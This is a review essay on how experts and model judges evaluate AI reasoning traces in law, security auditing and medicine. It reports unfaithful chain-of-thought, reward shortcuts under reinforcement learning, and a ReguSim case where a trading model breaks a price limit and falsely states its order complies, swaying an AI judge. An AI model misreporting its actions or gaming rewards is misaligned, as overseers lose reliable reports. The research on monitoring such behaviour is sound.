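A legal analysis can be correct in every sentence and still miss the issue that decides the case. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) measured such omissions. They used a language model to turn 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments into trees of issues, a dataset they call LEGIT. In one case, a deceased person's family sues an insurer. The claim for payment is at the top of the tree, and the issue below it is whether the policy covers the death, which depends on whether the accident was sudden, fortuitous and external.

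A model reads the facts and the claim, then predicts the court's order with reasons. It can score up to ten points:

- 5 points for the correct order
- 2 points for coverage, shared equally among the issues below the top
- 3 points for reaching the court's conclusion on those issues, shared the same way

Suppose a case has six such issues. A model that predicts the right order, mentions three issues and decides two of them correctly scores 5 + 3 × 2/6 + 2 × 3/6 = 7.

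GPT-4.1 scored highest of the 12 models, with an average of 5.71. In the insurance case, a paramedic's report misled OpenAI's o3 into concluding that the person had choked, which the researchers call a deduction error. A smaller model, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, never listed the three conditions for an accident, which they call a decomposition error. When two groups of lawyers independently applied the rubric to 44 cases, their scores agreed closely (Krippendorff's α of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model judges were more lenient than the lawyers and sometimes accepted a legal concept that was similar but not the same.

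Lee and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-4B by reinforcement learning, using the score as the reward. The model predicted more orders correctly and reached more correct conclusions on the issues, but it covered fewer issues. Mentioning an issue never loses points directly, even if the conclusion is wrong, but the researchers suggest that the model learned to avoid subtle issues because a mistake on one can lead to a wrong conclusion higher up the tree. Giving relevant statutes and precedents to a copy of the model without this training raised all three parts of the score, by about 0.4 points in total.

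A drop in coverage may be more harmful in practice than the scoring suggests, because a lawyer can disagree with a wrong conclusion but can't question an issue that was left out.

### Traces that a program can audit

Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write its traces in a form that a program can inspect. Each step has a name, inputs and an output, as in Python code, although no computer runs it. They first fine-tuned the model on traces in this format, many written by Claude, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in the right format.

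One of their tasks is to calculate a medical risk score from a patient's notes by applying a list of rules. Here is an invented trace in a simplified version of the format:

```
analyze_input(notes) -> rules: [age over 65, diabetes, systolic pressure over 160]
get_data(notes, "age") -> 71
eval_rule("age over 65", 71) -> 1
get_data(notes, "diabetes") -> yes
eval_rule("diabetes", yes) -> 1
sum_rules([1, 1]) -> 2
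```

A **structured audit** is a rule written by hand for one task. One requires the number of `eval_rule` steps to equal the number of rules that `analyze_input` found. This trace fails because it lists three rules but evaluates only two. Its score of 2 is still correct if the patient's systolic pressure is 150, but if the pressure is 170, the correct score is 3.

In the experiment, 14.0% of traces failed this audit. The model's answer was right in 21% of the traces that failed and 47% of those that passed. So about 57 of every 100 traces had wrong answers, and the audit caught only about 11 of those, or a fifth. It would miss an error such as `get_data` returning 71 for a patient aged 61, because the number of steps would still match.

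Some audits find real mistakes that have little effect on whether the answer is marked correct. For a second set of tasks, based on formulas, the researchers checked the arithmetic exactly. About half of the traces failed this check, but their answers were marked correct about as often as those from the other traces (84% and 83%), because the test accepted numbers close to the correct one.

A **typicality audit** checks traces without handwritten rules. The researchers reduced each trace to its sequence of step names and estimated how common that sequence was, much as a language model estimates how likely a sentence is. With the simplest version, the model answered 57% of the rule-based questions correctly when its trace was in the most typical third, and 32% when it was in the least typical third. But an unusual trace isn't necessarily wrong, and a model can repeat a mistake until it becomes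 typical. When the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 3.5 to use the format on these questions, its typical traces were less accurate than its unusual ones, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The format did not reduce accuracy on the rule-based questions. The model got 43.2% right, compared with 38.4% for a model trained in a similar way on ordinary traces. A law firm could write a comparable audit to check that a model had examined every clause in a contract, but a lawyer would still have to check what the model concluded about each clause.

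### Testing whether the steps drive the answer

All these checks compare a trace with outside facts. Researchers test faithfulness by altering the trace or the question. The hospital's software contract, for example, renews because notice arrived 87 days before the end date instead of the required 90. The table shows three ways to test a trace that reaches this answer.

| Intervention | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
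|---|---|---|
| Delete a step, or cut the trace short | The model needed that text | The text was unnecessary, or the model can do the work without writing it down |
| Change 87 days to 97 | If the new answer follows from the error, the model used that step | The model ignored the step or silently corrected it |
| Add "a senior partner thinks it doesn't renew" to the question | The hint affected the answer, so a trace that omits it is incomplete | The test shows nothing about whether the model would admit using a hint |

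The two possible readings in the top right cell are hard to tell apart. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that cutting off the end of a trace changed answers less than inserting a wrong number, particularly in models distilled from R1, possibly because the models continued the reasoning internally. Larger models depended less on the end of the trace, either because they reasoned better or because they had memorized the answers. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates that the last 15% to 30% of a trace usually has a negligible effect on the answer.

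Hint tests have a different weakness, which is that they detect only influences that researchers think to plant. A model may report following a planted hint, such as a partner's opinion, but never mention that a clause's heading decided its answer. *Lie to Me* notes that other researchers have found unfaithful traces without planting hints, and that these researchers treat faithfulness about hints as narrower than faithfulness in general.

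Measures of faithfulness can also conflict. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) used two of them to rank model-written explanations, and the two often favored different explanations. A higher score on one measure is therefore weak evidence that one model explains itself more faithfully than another.

### How training changes faithfulness

Fine-tuning on answers alone may leave no trace to test, as when Qwen's traces became empty after training on chemistry questions. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers usually keeps the trace, but can weaken its connection to the answer. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that in models that handle images and text, such training often made the reasoning less consistent with the final answer. Rewarding correct answers only when the reasoning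 supported them helped preserve consistency, but the models could still learn shortcuts that earned the reward.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison for training on traces in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. At each step, they used a model's internal activity to estimate how probable the correct answer already was, and compared this with whether the trace had stated that answer yet. Across nine models and seven sets of questions, the two matched on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the internal estimate had already stopped changing but the model kept writing. Replacing the text of such steps barely changed accuracy.

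The nine models included three pairs, each made up of an ordinary Qwen2.5 model and a model with the same architecture that had been through DeepSeek's R1 distillation.

| Size | Ordinary model | R1-distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 72.4% | 71.9% |
| 14 billion | 50.1% | 55.7% |
| 32 billion | 66.3% | 55.7% |

Distillation made almost no difference to the smallest model, improved the match in the middle one and reduced it in the largest. The two models in each pair also differ in ways other than their exposure to traces, so these results don't show that training on traces makes models either more faithful or less faithful.

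They also measure when the model reached an answer, which is only part of faithfulness. A lawyer might see at once that a notice was late and then write down the reasons that made it obvious. If a model did the same, Li, Yang and colleagues would count its later steps as mismatches.

The amount of training may matter too. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) followed models as they learned from traces. Partway through training, the models often gave correct answers with wrong or contradictory traces, but this became less common with further training. A developer who stops as soon as accuracy looks good could end up with a model whose traces are at their least faithful.

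Developers can also train for faithfulness directly. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) distinguish two routes from the question to the answer, one through the trace and one that bypasses it. They trained models to send more of the relevant information through the trace. The traces then showed the models' use of shortcuts more clearly, and in some settings wrong hints misled the models less often. *LIFT* (2025) similarly alters individual steps to score how much they matter, then fine-tunes the model.

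### Faithful traces can still be hard to check

Even a faithful trace helps only if someone can judge it correctly. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which they define as whether a particular checker can detect a problem from the trace and answer more accurately than a simple baseline. Monitorability therefore depends on the checker as well as the trace.

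In their first experiment, the researchers had a reasoning model analyze code for vulnerabilities and found a pattern in its internal activity associated with having identified one. Suppressing this pattern changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while suppressing random patterns changed 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that what the model wrote about vulnerabilities was connected to its verdicts.

Three judge models then rated each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. They had the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, but their majority verdict was right only 42% of the time. Calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Across three reasoning models, the judges labeled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

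One analysis claimed that null characters inside a text would make a program reserve too little memory, causing an overflow. The judges accepted this unanimously, but two human reviewers rejected the analysis. The overflow cannot happen because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. Given the same material, humans agreed with each other moderately well (Cohen's κ of 0.56), while the judges' agreement with either human was slight (about 0.15).

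Sun and Meng's judge agreed with security researchers far more closely. It had the code change that fixed each flaw and only needed to decide whether the explanation matched that change, which is probably an easier task. A judge that works well on one security task may not work on another.

The second experiment had the opposite result. The researchers added a false hint that an expert favored a wrong answer, and a monitor correctly classified all 22 test cases as influenced by the hint or not. The monitor didn't need the trace, because the influenced cases were the ones with the hinted answer. The trace mentioned the hint in 73% of a selected set of cases, but the researchers could not establish that these mentions described how the hint had affected the model. They conclude that a university could use such a monitor to flag answers in similar cases, but should not show students the trace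 as an account of how the model reached its answer.

### When true reasons are enough

An unfaithful trace can still contain true reasons that an expert can check. Li, Ma and colleagues accept that imperfect traces can be useful, and Jiang, Peng and colleagues audit medical steps without asking whether the model used them. If a lawyer confirms the notice clauses and dates in the trace, the hospital's contract renews, whether or not the model used them to reach its answer.

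An expert can rely on true reasons, whether or not they drove the model's answer, when those reasons settle the question by themselves and the expert can verify each one. A security auditor can run the attack that an explanation describes. A physician can recalculate a risk score from the patient's chart. The benefit then depends on how long the checking takes, and a trace with errors in half its steps may take more time than it saves.

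Correct reasons are not enough when the expert has to rely on something the trace leaves out. Confirming three risk factors in an explanation doesn't confirm a dementia prediction that rests on many more. A physician who wants to know whether the model gives too much weight to a patient's age or postcode needs a faithful account of how the model reached its prediction, or tests that change those details and check whether the prediction changes. A lawyer who uses the reasons for one flag to decide how far to trust the next needs the same kind of evidence.

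"No problems found" is also hard to verify, because the expert has to look for whatever the model missed. Security models are weakest when the problem is something missing from the code. In Sun and Meng's experiment, DeepSeek with DREA judged both the vulnerable and the fixed version correctly in 71.4% of pairs involving code injection, where an attacker gets a program to run the attacker's own code. For missing or faulty access controls, none of the three models exceeded 20%. Each type had only a few pairs, but an auditor would still have to check access controls independently, even if the model argued well that they had no problems.

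## Ratings by smart-contract security auditors

R2Vul's two annotators ranked explanations for 100 functions, while smart-contract researchers have collected expert scores for about 6,000 explanations.

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. It can hold money and pay it out according to its code. Developers usually can't change the code once it is running, so they often pay auditors to look for flaws first.

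### A refund that pays too early

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Smart-LLaMA*, discuss a contract that collects money from investors and can refund them. Its refund function works roughly like this:

```
refund(investor):            only the owner may call this
    amount = balance[investor]
    send amount to investor
    balance[investor] = 0
```

The function pays before it updates the balance. Suppose anyone could call it. The contract holds 100 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), and an attacker has paid in 10. The attacker's account can itself be a smart contract, with code that runs whenever money arrives. It calls `refund` and receives 10 ether. Its code then calls `refund` again before the first call has updated the balance. The recorded balance is still 10, so the contract pays another 10, and this repeats until the money runs out. This flaw is called a reentrancy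 bug. An attack of this kind on an investment fund called the DAO took ether worth $60 million.

The owner restriction blocks the attack. When the owner refunds the attacker, the attacker's code still calls `refund` a second time, but the contract rejects that call because it comes from the attacker's account, so the attacker gets 10 ether only once.

A good explanation of this function has to mention that the contract pays before it updates the balance, because an auditor will spot this dangerous order and want to know why it is harmless here. An explanation that said only this would be true but would lead an auditor to the wrong verdict, so it also has to say that the second call would come from the investor and would fail. It should also state that the verdict assumes that the owner is not an attacker and that no unrestricted function pays out of the same balance.

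Three other detection tools flagged this function, but Smart-LLaMA, the model Yu and colleagues trained, correctly classified it as safe. Its explanation included both the owner restriction and the order of the steps, so an auditor could check it against the code quickly. However, it left out why the restriction stops the second call. It also began with the claim that the contract was secure and ended with the weaker claim that the restriction "significantly mitigates" the risk.

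### How Smart-LLaMA learned to explain

Smart-LLaMA is based on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, in the version with 8 billion parameters. The researchers first continued its pretraining on about 186,000 contracts, mixed with general text and code. They then prepared explanations for four types of flaw:

- reentrancy
- reliance on the blockchain's timestamps, which the people who add new blocks can manipulate
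- numbers that overflow the space reserved for them
- misuse of `delegatecall`, a command that lets another contract's code change this contract's data

Two larger models wrote the explanations from prompts that contained the correct label. A third model, Llama-3.1-70B, scored them for correctness, completeness and conciseness, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring ones. Eight PhD students who specialize in smart-contract flaws then worked in pairs, one pair per type of flaw, to review the selected explanations and correct errors and omissions. The final training set had 6,249 examples. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this process can't guarantee that every reasoning step is correct.

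Four security experts then scored Smart-LLaMA's explanations for all 881 test cases on a scale of 1 to 4. They also scored explanations by the untuned Llama model. Smart-LLaMA got the top mark for correctness in 69.5% of cases, compared with 33.3% for the untuned model. The figures were 57.1% and 22.4% for completeness, and 65.6% and 17.5% for conciseness. Smart-LLaMA tended to repeat itself, so the researchers kept only the first part of its output, which may have helped its conciseness scores. The experts gave 95 of its 881 explanations a 1 or 2 for correctness.

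The untuned model is a weak baseline for Smart-LLaMA. According to the published accuracy figures, it got 417 of the 881 verdicts wrong, mostly by flagging safe contracts. Newer untuned models can also flag too many safe contracts. In *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026), the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 found every reentrancy bug but also flagged 75% of the contracts that had none. One of the larger models that generated the training explanations would have been a stronger baseline, but the experts did not rate any explanations from those models for the test cases.

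### Comparing explanations with labels alone

Yu and colleagues also trained a version of the model on labels without explanations. Its F1 on reentrancy was 6.0, compared with 88.4 for the full model, and they conclude that detailed reasoning is particularly important for this type of flaw.

But the label-only model barely worked. The reentrancy test had 218 contracts, 64 of them vulnerable. The model's F1 of 6.0 and accuracy of 71.1% imply that it flagged three contracts, two of them correctly, and missed the other 62 vulnerable ones. The untuned model had an F1 of 44.2. The table compares the accuracy of both trained models with that of always giving the more common answer.

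| Type of flaw | Always the same answer | Trained on labels only | Trained on labels and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | 70.6 | 71.1 | 93.1 |
| Timestamps | 62.3 | 54.6 | 95.2 |
| Overflow | 67.2 | 59.9 | 89.8 |
| Delegatecall | 72.5 | 67.6 | 94.5 |

For three of the four types of flaw, the label-only model did worse than a program that ignores the code. This suggests that something went wrong in its training, so the comparison is little help in judging what explanations add to a working detector. Labels can be enough to train one, since PSCVFinder, an older tool that learns from labels, reached 89.6% accuracy on the same delegatecall cases.

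iAudit, an earlier system described in *Combining Fine-tuning and LLM-based Agents for Intuitive Smart Contract Auditing with Justifications* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2024), gave the opposite result. It splits the work between two fine-tuned models, a detector and a reasoner. The detector learns only from labels and takes a majority vote over five differently worded prompts. The reasoner receives the verdict and writes up to ten explanations for it, and two further models select which one to show through a debate.

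iAudit's label-only detector classified 91.1% of test functions correctly. A single model trained to give both a verdict and reasons did worse, whether the verdict or the reasons came first. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the label's small share of the training loss, and adding label-only examples improved the single model. The two projects used different data and training methods, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But iAudit's comparison is more informative because its label-only detector clearly worked.

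iAudit was good at detection, but its explanations were often inaccurate. With GPT-4 as the judge, 38.0% of them matched the cause given in the professional audit report, compared with 24.1% of GPT-4's own explanations.

### Smart-LLaMA-DPO

The Smart-LLaMA team noticed that supervised fine-tuning could leave a model with the right verdict and the wrong reason. *Smart-LLaMA-DPO* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a contract that the team's fine-tuned model correctly called safe, while claiming that the balance was reduced before an external call. According to the paper, the call came first, although the paper's introduction seems to give the opposite order for the same function.

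They tried to fix such errors with direct preference optimization, using 1,442 pairs of explanations. The preferred explanation in each pair was one that experts had corrected. The rejected one was a lower-scoring explanation that experts had rewritten to be basically correct but shallow. A rejected explanation of a reentrancy bug, for example, might point out an external call without analyzing the order of the steps.

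Unlike R2Vul's pairs, these pairs can contrast two explanations of the same correct verdict. However, the rejected explanation may be shallow without being false. According to one passage in the paper, some rejected explanations get the order of updates wrong, but if most were only shallow, the pairs mainly taught the model to write fuller explanations.

The test's fifth category covered flaws that automated tools rarely catch, such as a lending contract's reliance on a trading pool's current price, which an attacker can briefly manipulate. Five security experts, each responsible for one category, scored 1,061 explanations from each of four systems. For correctness, 81.2% of Smart-LLaMA-DPO's explanations got a 3 or 4, compared with 70.2% for iAudit, 66.0% for FTSmartAudit (another fine-tuned model) and 64.3% for untuned Llama.

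The experts did not score the model before preference optimization, so their ratings can't show what the preference pairs contributed. iAudit was also at a disadvantage because four of the five categories were traditional flaws. Its designers built it for logic flaws and say that reentrancy and overflow are not its main use. Even after Yu and colleagues retrained it on their own data, it got about a third of the verdicts wrong.

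Separating the verdict from the reasons also caused problems. iAudit flagged a refund function similar to the one above as vulnerable to reentrancy, but its explanation described the contract as updating the balance before paying, which would have been safe. A fairer test of the explanations would compare them only on contracts that both systems had classified correctly.

### High marks for wrong verdicts

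The table compares the correctness ratings with the share of wrong verdicts, calculated from each system's published accuracy. The first two rows come from the Smart-LLaMA study and the other four from the Smart-LLaMA-DPO study. The error rates in those four rows are estimates because the researchers sampled the explanations from a larger test set. All figures are percentages.

| Explanations by | Wrong verdicts | Experts gave 1 or 2 | Experts gave 4 | Model judge gave 4 |
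|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama | 47.3 | 31.6 | 33.3 | 61.9 |
| Smart-LLaMA | 7.2 | 10.8 | 69.5 | 89.4 |
| Untuned Llama | 50.9 | 35.7 | 33.6 | 54.6 |
| FTSmartAudit | 36.7 | 34.0 | 32.8 | 53.3 |
| iAudit | 34.6 | 29.8 | 36.6 | 67.2 |
| Smart-LLaMA-DPO | 6.0 | 18.9 | 60.9 | 78.6 |

Experts gave Smart-LLaMA-DPO's explanations low marks about three times as often as its verdicts were wrong. At least one in eight of its explanations therefore got a low mark even though the verdict was correct, much like the "lucky hits" in Sun and Meng's experiment.

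The untuned model in the Smart-LLaMA study shows the reverse. It got 417 verdicts wrong, but the experts gave only 278 of its explanations a 1 or 2 for correctness. If the explanations came from the same outputs as the verdicts, at least 139 explanations for wrong verdicts still got a 3 or 4. A 3 means that the explanation locates the major vulnerabilities, with minor omissions. Some raters may have disagreed with the official labels, or given credit to false alarms that described the code accurately.

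Another possible reason is that the experts had little time. In the first study, four experts spent eight hours each on 1,762 explanations, or about 65 seconds per explanation. In the second, five experts spent eight hours each on 4,244 explanations, or about 34 seconds per explanation. In that time they had to read the explanation, compare it with the contract, give three scores and write down their reasons. Tracing the order of calls through an unfamiliar contract takes longer than that, so the correctness scores probably measure how plausible an explanation seemed to a specialist more than how accurate it was.

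Neither paper says that the experts did not know which model wrote each explanation. Blinding would have been difficult anyway, since a fine-tuned model's style is easy to recognize after a few examples.

In the Smart-LLaMA study, more than one expert scored 20% of the samples, and the experts discussed differences of more than one point. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed. The Smart-LLaMA-DPO paper doesn't mention any samples scored by more than one expert. If the reentrancy expert was strict and the timestamp expert lenient, the model would seem worse at explaining reentrancy. Comparisons between systems are more reliable, as long as each expert scored all four systems.

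Three security experts assessed 300 pieces of code for *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025). They agreed less about the quality of the security reasoning (0.61) than about whether the code was secure (0.79), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

The experts also scored explanations without having to use them. Neither study measured whether auditors found more bugs, rejected more false alarms or finished sooner with the explanations than with the verdicts alone.

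### Model judges and experts

The model judge in both studies was Llama-3.1-70B, which had also selected the explanations used for training. It gave 89.4% of Smart-LLaMA's explanations the top mark for correctness, 20 percentage points more than the experts did.

The judge was harsher than the experts on some of the untuned model's explanations and more lenient on others. It gave 140 of that model's explanations the lowest mark for correctness, while the experts gave that mark to only 33. It also gave the untuned model far more top marks than the experts did, so Smart-LLaMA's lead in top marks was 28 points in the judge's ratings and 36 in the experts'.

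In the Smart-LLaMA-DPO study, the judge and the experts disagreed about which system was clearer. The judge gave the top mark for clarity to 70.4% of iAudit's explanations and 53.3% of Smart-LLaMA-DPO's. The experts gave it to 44.6% of iAudit's and 53.6% of Smart-LLaMA-DPO's. Both papers report only totals, so readers can't tell how often the judge and the experts gave the same explanation the same mark.

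Yu and colleagues chose this judge after it agreed with experts on 36 of 40 sample explanations, compared with 35 for GPT-4o. Forty samples are too few to tell which of the two agrees with experts more often, or to show that a judge gives many more top marks than experts do.

When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B to find reentrancy bugs itself, it flagged all 218 contracts in the first study's test as vulnerable. A judge that can't tell safe contracts from vulnerable ones has little basis for grading explanations of the difference, unless it has a reliable reference, as Sun and Meng's judge did.

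Model judges remain common in this field. *Decoupled Smart Contract Audits* (2026) calls expert evaluation the gold standard but uses a model as the judge, partly because its scores barely changed between runs, although consistent scores can still be wrong. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls scores that GPT-4o assigned "expert-level assessment". The people in that study checked the dataset, not the models' explanations.

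### Newer studies with security experts

A later study by several of the same researchers used a better rating procedure. In *Towards Secure and Explainable Smart Contract Generation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a reasoning trace and then the contract code. Six experts, each with more than five years' experience, first scored 30 practice samples independently and agreed closely (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two experts then scored each trace, and a third settled differences of two or more points.

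The traces got high-quality ratings for functionality in 82.7% of cases, security in 85.3% and clarity in 90.7%. But only 53.8% of the functions the model wrote compiled and passed all their functional tests. A trace can describe a sound plan that the code fails to carry out, so a developer who approves the trace still has to test the code. The study is about writing contracts, so it doesn't show whether traces help auditors find flaws in contracts written by others.

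All three sets of ratings come from one group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and no independent team appears to have repeated them. The flaws have also become easier for AI to find. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that most of the AI agents it tested caught straightforward reentrancy bugs but consistently missed flaws specific to one project's design, and it recommends that human auditors concentrate on those. The fifth category in the Smart-LLaMA-DPO study is the closest to these project-specific flaws, but the published ratings combine all five categories.

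*Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* (2026) surveyed 150 professional developers and found that unclear explanations were among the main barriers to trusting automated tools, along with false alarms and slow feedback.

Researchers can also measure whether a tool helps people find flaws. In *SmartGraphical* (2026), 100 professional developers audited two contracts based on hacked projects. They detected the flaws more often with the tool's warnings than without them, but the warnings came from fixed rules and diagrams, not from a language model trained on explanations. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) measured the accuracy and speed of 167 security analysts, but they were reviewing suspicious emails rather than contracts.

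### Financial auditors

Financial auditors have a similar task, comparing a company's accounts with a long list of rules and justifying each conclusion. The computer science literature appears to contain no study in which they rated explanations from a model trained on reasoning traces, but accounting journals may contain one. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, mentions a benchmark for auditing financial statements and work on using ChatGPT as an auditor's "co-pilot".

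In the closest study, *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2025), financial auditors supplied the correct answers but did not rate the models' explanations. Auditors at the accounting firm PwC Germany marked whether passages in financial reports met particular accounting rules. The researchers then prompted six older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, to make the same judgments without any fine-tuning. The models did better when they had to choose from a fixed set of answers than when they could also explain their answers.

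*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how reasons affect a compliance check, using language models as both trader and judge. One model traded in a simulated market and gave reasons for its orders, and another judged whether each order was allowed. In one case the trading model wrote that a share had risen 15.4%, well past a 10% daily limit, then placed the order anyway and wrote that the order complied with every rule. Anthropic's Claude Fable accepted more orders that broke the simulation's rules when it could read the trader's reasons. An explicit instruction to check the order reduced this error.

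## Ratings by physicians and lawyers

Most of the explanations that physicians and lawyers have rated came from general models not fine-tuned for medicine or law. Two medical models trained on reasoning traces are exceptions, as is MedCEG, though its experts mainly checked the scores of model judges.

### Guidelines turned into code

A clinical guideline consists largely of conditions and actions, such as lowering a dose when the patient's kidneys work poorly. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to turn recommendations from 841 US guideline documents into decision trees, which a program converted into 2,793 short Python functions. Running a function on an invented patient gives the recommended action and the path through the tree that leads to it. GPT-5.4 then described that path in words to produce a training trace. This leaves less room for invented reasons than an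 ordinary hindsight rationale does, although any mistake in a function carries over into its traces.

About half of the 10,000 training questions are counterfactual. Each gives a case and the recommended action but hides one detail. The task is to infer that detail, then work out what the guideline recommends after another detail changes. In about a quarter of the questions where the hidden detail was a yes or no, both values fitted the case equally well. The training trace still presented one of them as the correct inference, so the student model learned to assert details that could not be inferred from the case.

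Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on these traces, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in the right format. The model's average accuracy on four medical tests rose from 53.3% to 58.9%.

### Two physicians, thirty correct diagnoses

Two practising physicians compared MedGuideX's explanations with GPT-5's on 30 diagnostic cases. For each case, they saw the correct diagnosis and both models' responses, unlabelled and in random order. Each physician judged 20 cases, including ten that both judged, which gave 40 judgments per question.

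| Which response... | MedGuideX | GPT-5 | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps closer to the evidence in the case? | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| has more valid clinical reasoning? | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| is more complete? | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| is more concise? | 17 | 16 | 7 |

The paper reports a "win rate" of 85% for the first question, but this excludes ties. The physicians preferred MedGuideX in 17 of 40 judgments, or 43%.

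These results apply only to the selected cases, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers chose cases that favoured MedGuideX's explanations on the same four questions. They also required MedGuideX's explanation to cover at least as many of the original clinicians' reasons as GPT-5's did, which helps to explain the 36 to 3 result for completeness.

Both models had also diagnosed all 30 cases correctly. On the full test of 897 cases, MedGuideX was right in 371 and GPT-5 in 493. A physician who used MedGuideX on cases like those in the full test would get a wrong diagnosis 59% of the time, and the ratings don't measure how convincing its explanations are when the diagnosis is wrong. The raters also knew the correct diagnosis and could check whether the reasons led to it, while a physician at work needs the reasons to judge whether the model's diagnosis is correct.

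The physicians did not rate the Qwen model before training, so their preferences can't show what the traces contributed.

### Recalling clinicians' reasons

The 30 cases came from MedCaseReasoning, a dataset of published case reports with diagnostic reasoning written by clinicians. It includes about 13,000 training cases that developers can use to fine-tune models on clinicians' reasoning, but Shen and colleagues used the dataset only for testing.

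The dataset measures reasoning by recall, the share of the clinicians' steps that the model's explanation covers. A judge model checks whether the explanation covers each step, explicitly or implicitly. MedGuideX scored 62.8% and GPT-5 50.8%. Like MedCEG's reward, recall doesn't penalize invented additions.

A separate test, which included wrong answers, checked whether the stated reasons supported the answer. The researchers had another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, use guidelines that were not in the training data to write 100 patient cases and two altered versions of each, along with the correct action for all 300. A model got credit for its reasoning only if it identified the deciding facts, applied the rule with any exceptions and reached the correct action. Two judge models scored the responses, and a medical expert agreed with 47 of 50 sampled verdicts.

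MedGuideX chose the correct action in 68.3% of cases, and the judges accepted its reasoning in 58.9% and 60.1%. The untrained Qwen model chose the correct action in 58.7%, and the judges accepted its reasoning in 51.8% and 50.2%. Training therefore improved both actions and reasoning. But for both models, the judges did not accept the reasoning behind 12% to 14% of the correct actions, so MedGuideX's correct actions were no more likely than Qwen's to be backed by sound reasoning.

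### MedAgent-R1: claims with citations

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search guidelines, drug labels and research abstracts, then summarize the evidence with a citation for each claim. They first fine-tuned it on 38,000 traces written with two larger models. They then trained two versions by reinforcement learning, rewarding one for correct answers only. The other was rewarded for a correct answer only if a separate model judged that every claim followed from a passage it cited.

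The two versions answered about the same share of exam questions correctly (74.6% and 75.1%). But 31.8% of the claims by the answer-only version had no citation or one that didn't support them, compared with 4.7% for the other version. The figure after fine-tuning alone was 16.5%, so rewarding only answers made the explanations worse.

In one example, both versions correctly recommended metformin and empagliflozin for a patient with diabetes and a previous heart attack. The answer-only version added that a trial had found 38% fewer major cardiovascular events with drugs like empagliflozin. The trial found 14% fewer of those events, and the 38% was the reduction in deaths from cardiovascular causes. A physician could not detect this error without looking up the trial, and might overestimate how much the drug would help.

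Three board-certified physicians rated explanations for 200 questions without knowing which model had written them. For use of evidence, they gave the version with the citation requirement an average of 4.32 out of 5 and the answer-only version 2.87. They also scored clinical accuracy and safety, and flagged factual, logical and citation errors and safety concerns. The paper gives no averages for accuracy or safety and no counts of the errors. The physicians agreed well on all three scores (Krippendorff's α of 0.72 for evidence, 0.78 for accuracy and 0.81 for safety).

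This is a fairer comparison than MedGuideX's because the two versions had the same starting model and training traces, and nearly the same accuracy. The difference in ratings therefore comes from the reward. However, both versions had learned from traces, so the ratings don't show whether traces are better than answers alone. The same physicians had written lists of the evidence a good answer to these questions should contain, so they may have noticed gaps that a busy colleague would miss.

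Chen and colleagues also replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones to test whether the model used the evidence to choose its answer. Accuracy fell by 16.6 percentage points for the version with the citation requirement and by 5.2 points for the answer-only version, which had apparently relied more on information learned in training.

### General models in medicine

General reasoning models can also get high marks from clinicians. In *Intelligence without intuition*, Knauer, Kalmring and Rodner (2026) gave five published cases of low-back pain to Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, without fine-tuning the models. The models had to suggest a diagnosis, revise it after further tests and plan the treatment, summarizing their reasoning at each stage. Five Austrian physiotherapists with more than five years' experience scored the results from 0 to 10. The median was 8 or 9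 for every model on every criterion, and no score was below 4.

The physiotherapists were much more critical in their written comments than in their ratings. They found the reasoning checklist-like and too attached to the first hypothesis. Gemini switched from a slipped disc to pain in a pelvic joint without mentioning its earlier explanation. R1 suggested some treatments that would have been unsafe before a full medical check. A physiotherapist would want to know this, but the median rating of 8 doesn't show it.

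The five raters also disagreed about which outputs were better. Their intraclass correlation, which measures how reliably the raters' average score separates good outputs from bad ones, was 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For conceptual reasoning, the study's main measure, it was 0.00, and one physiotherapist didn't score that measure. The researchers suggest that physiotherapists may already disagree about how to treat back pain. The medians therefore show that the raters were generally impressed, but are little use for comparing models.

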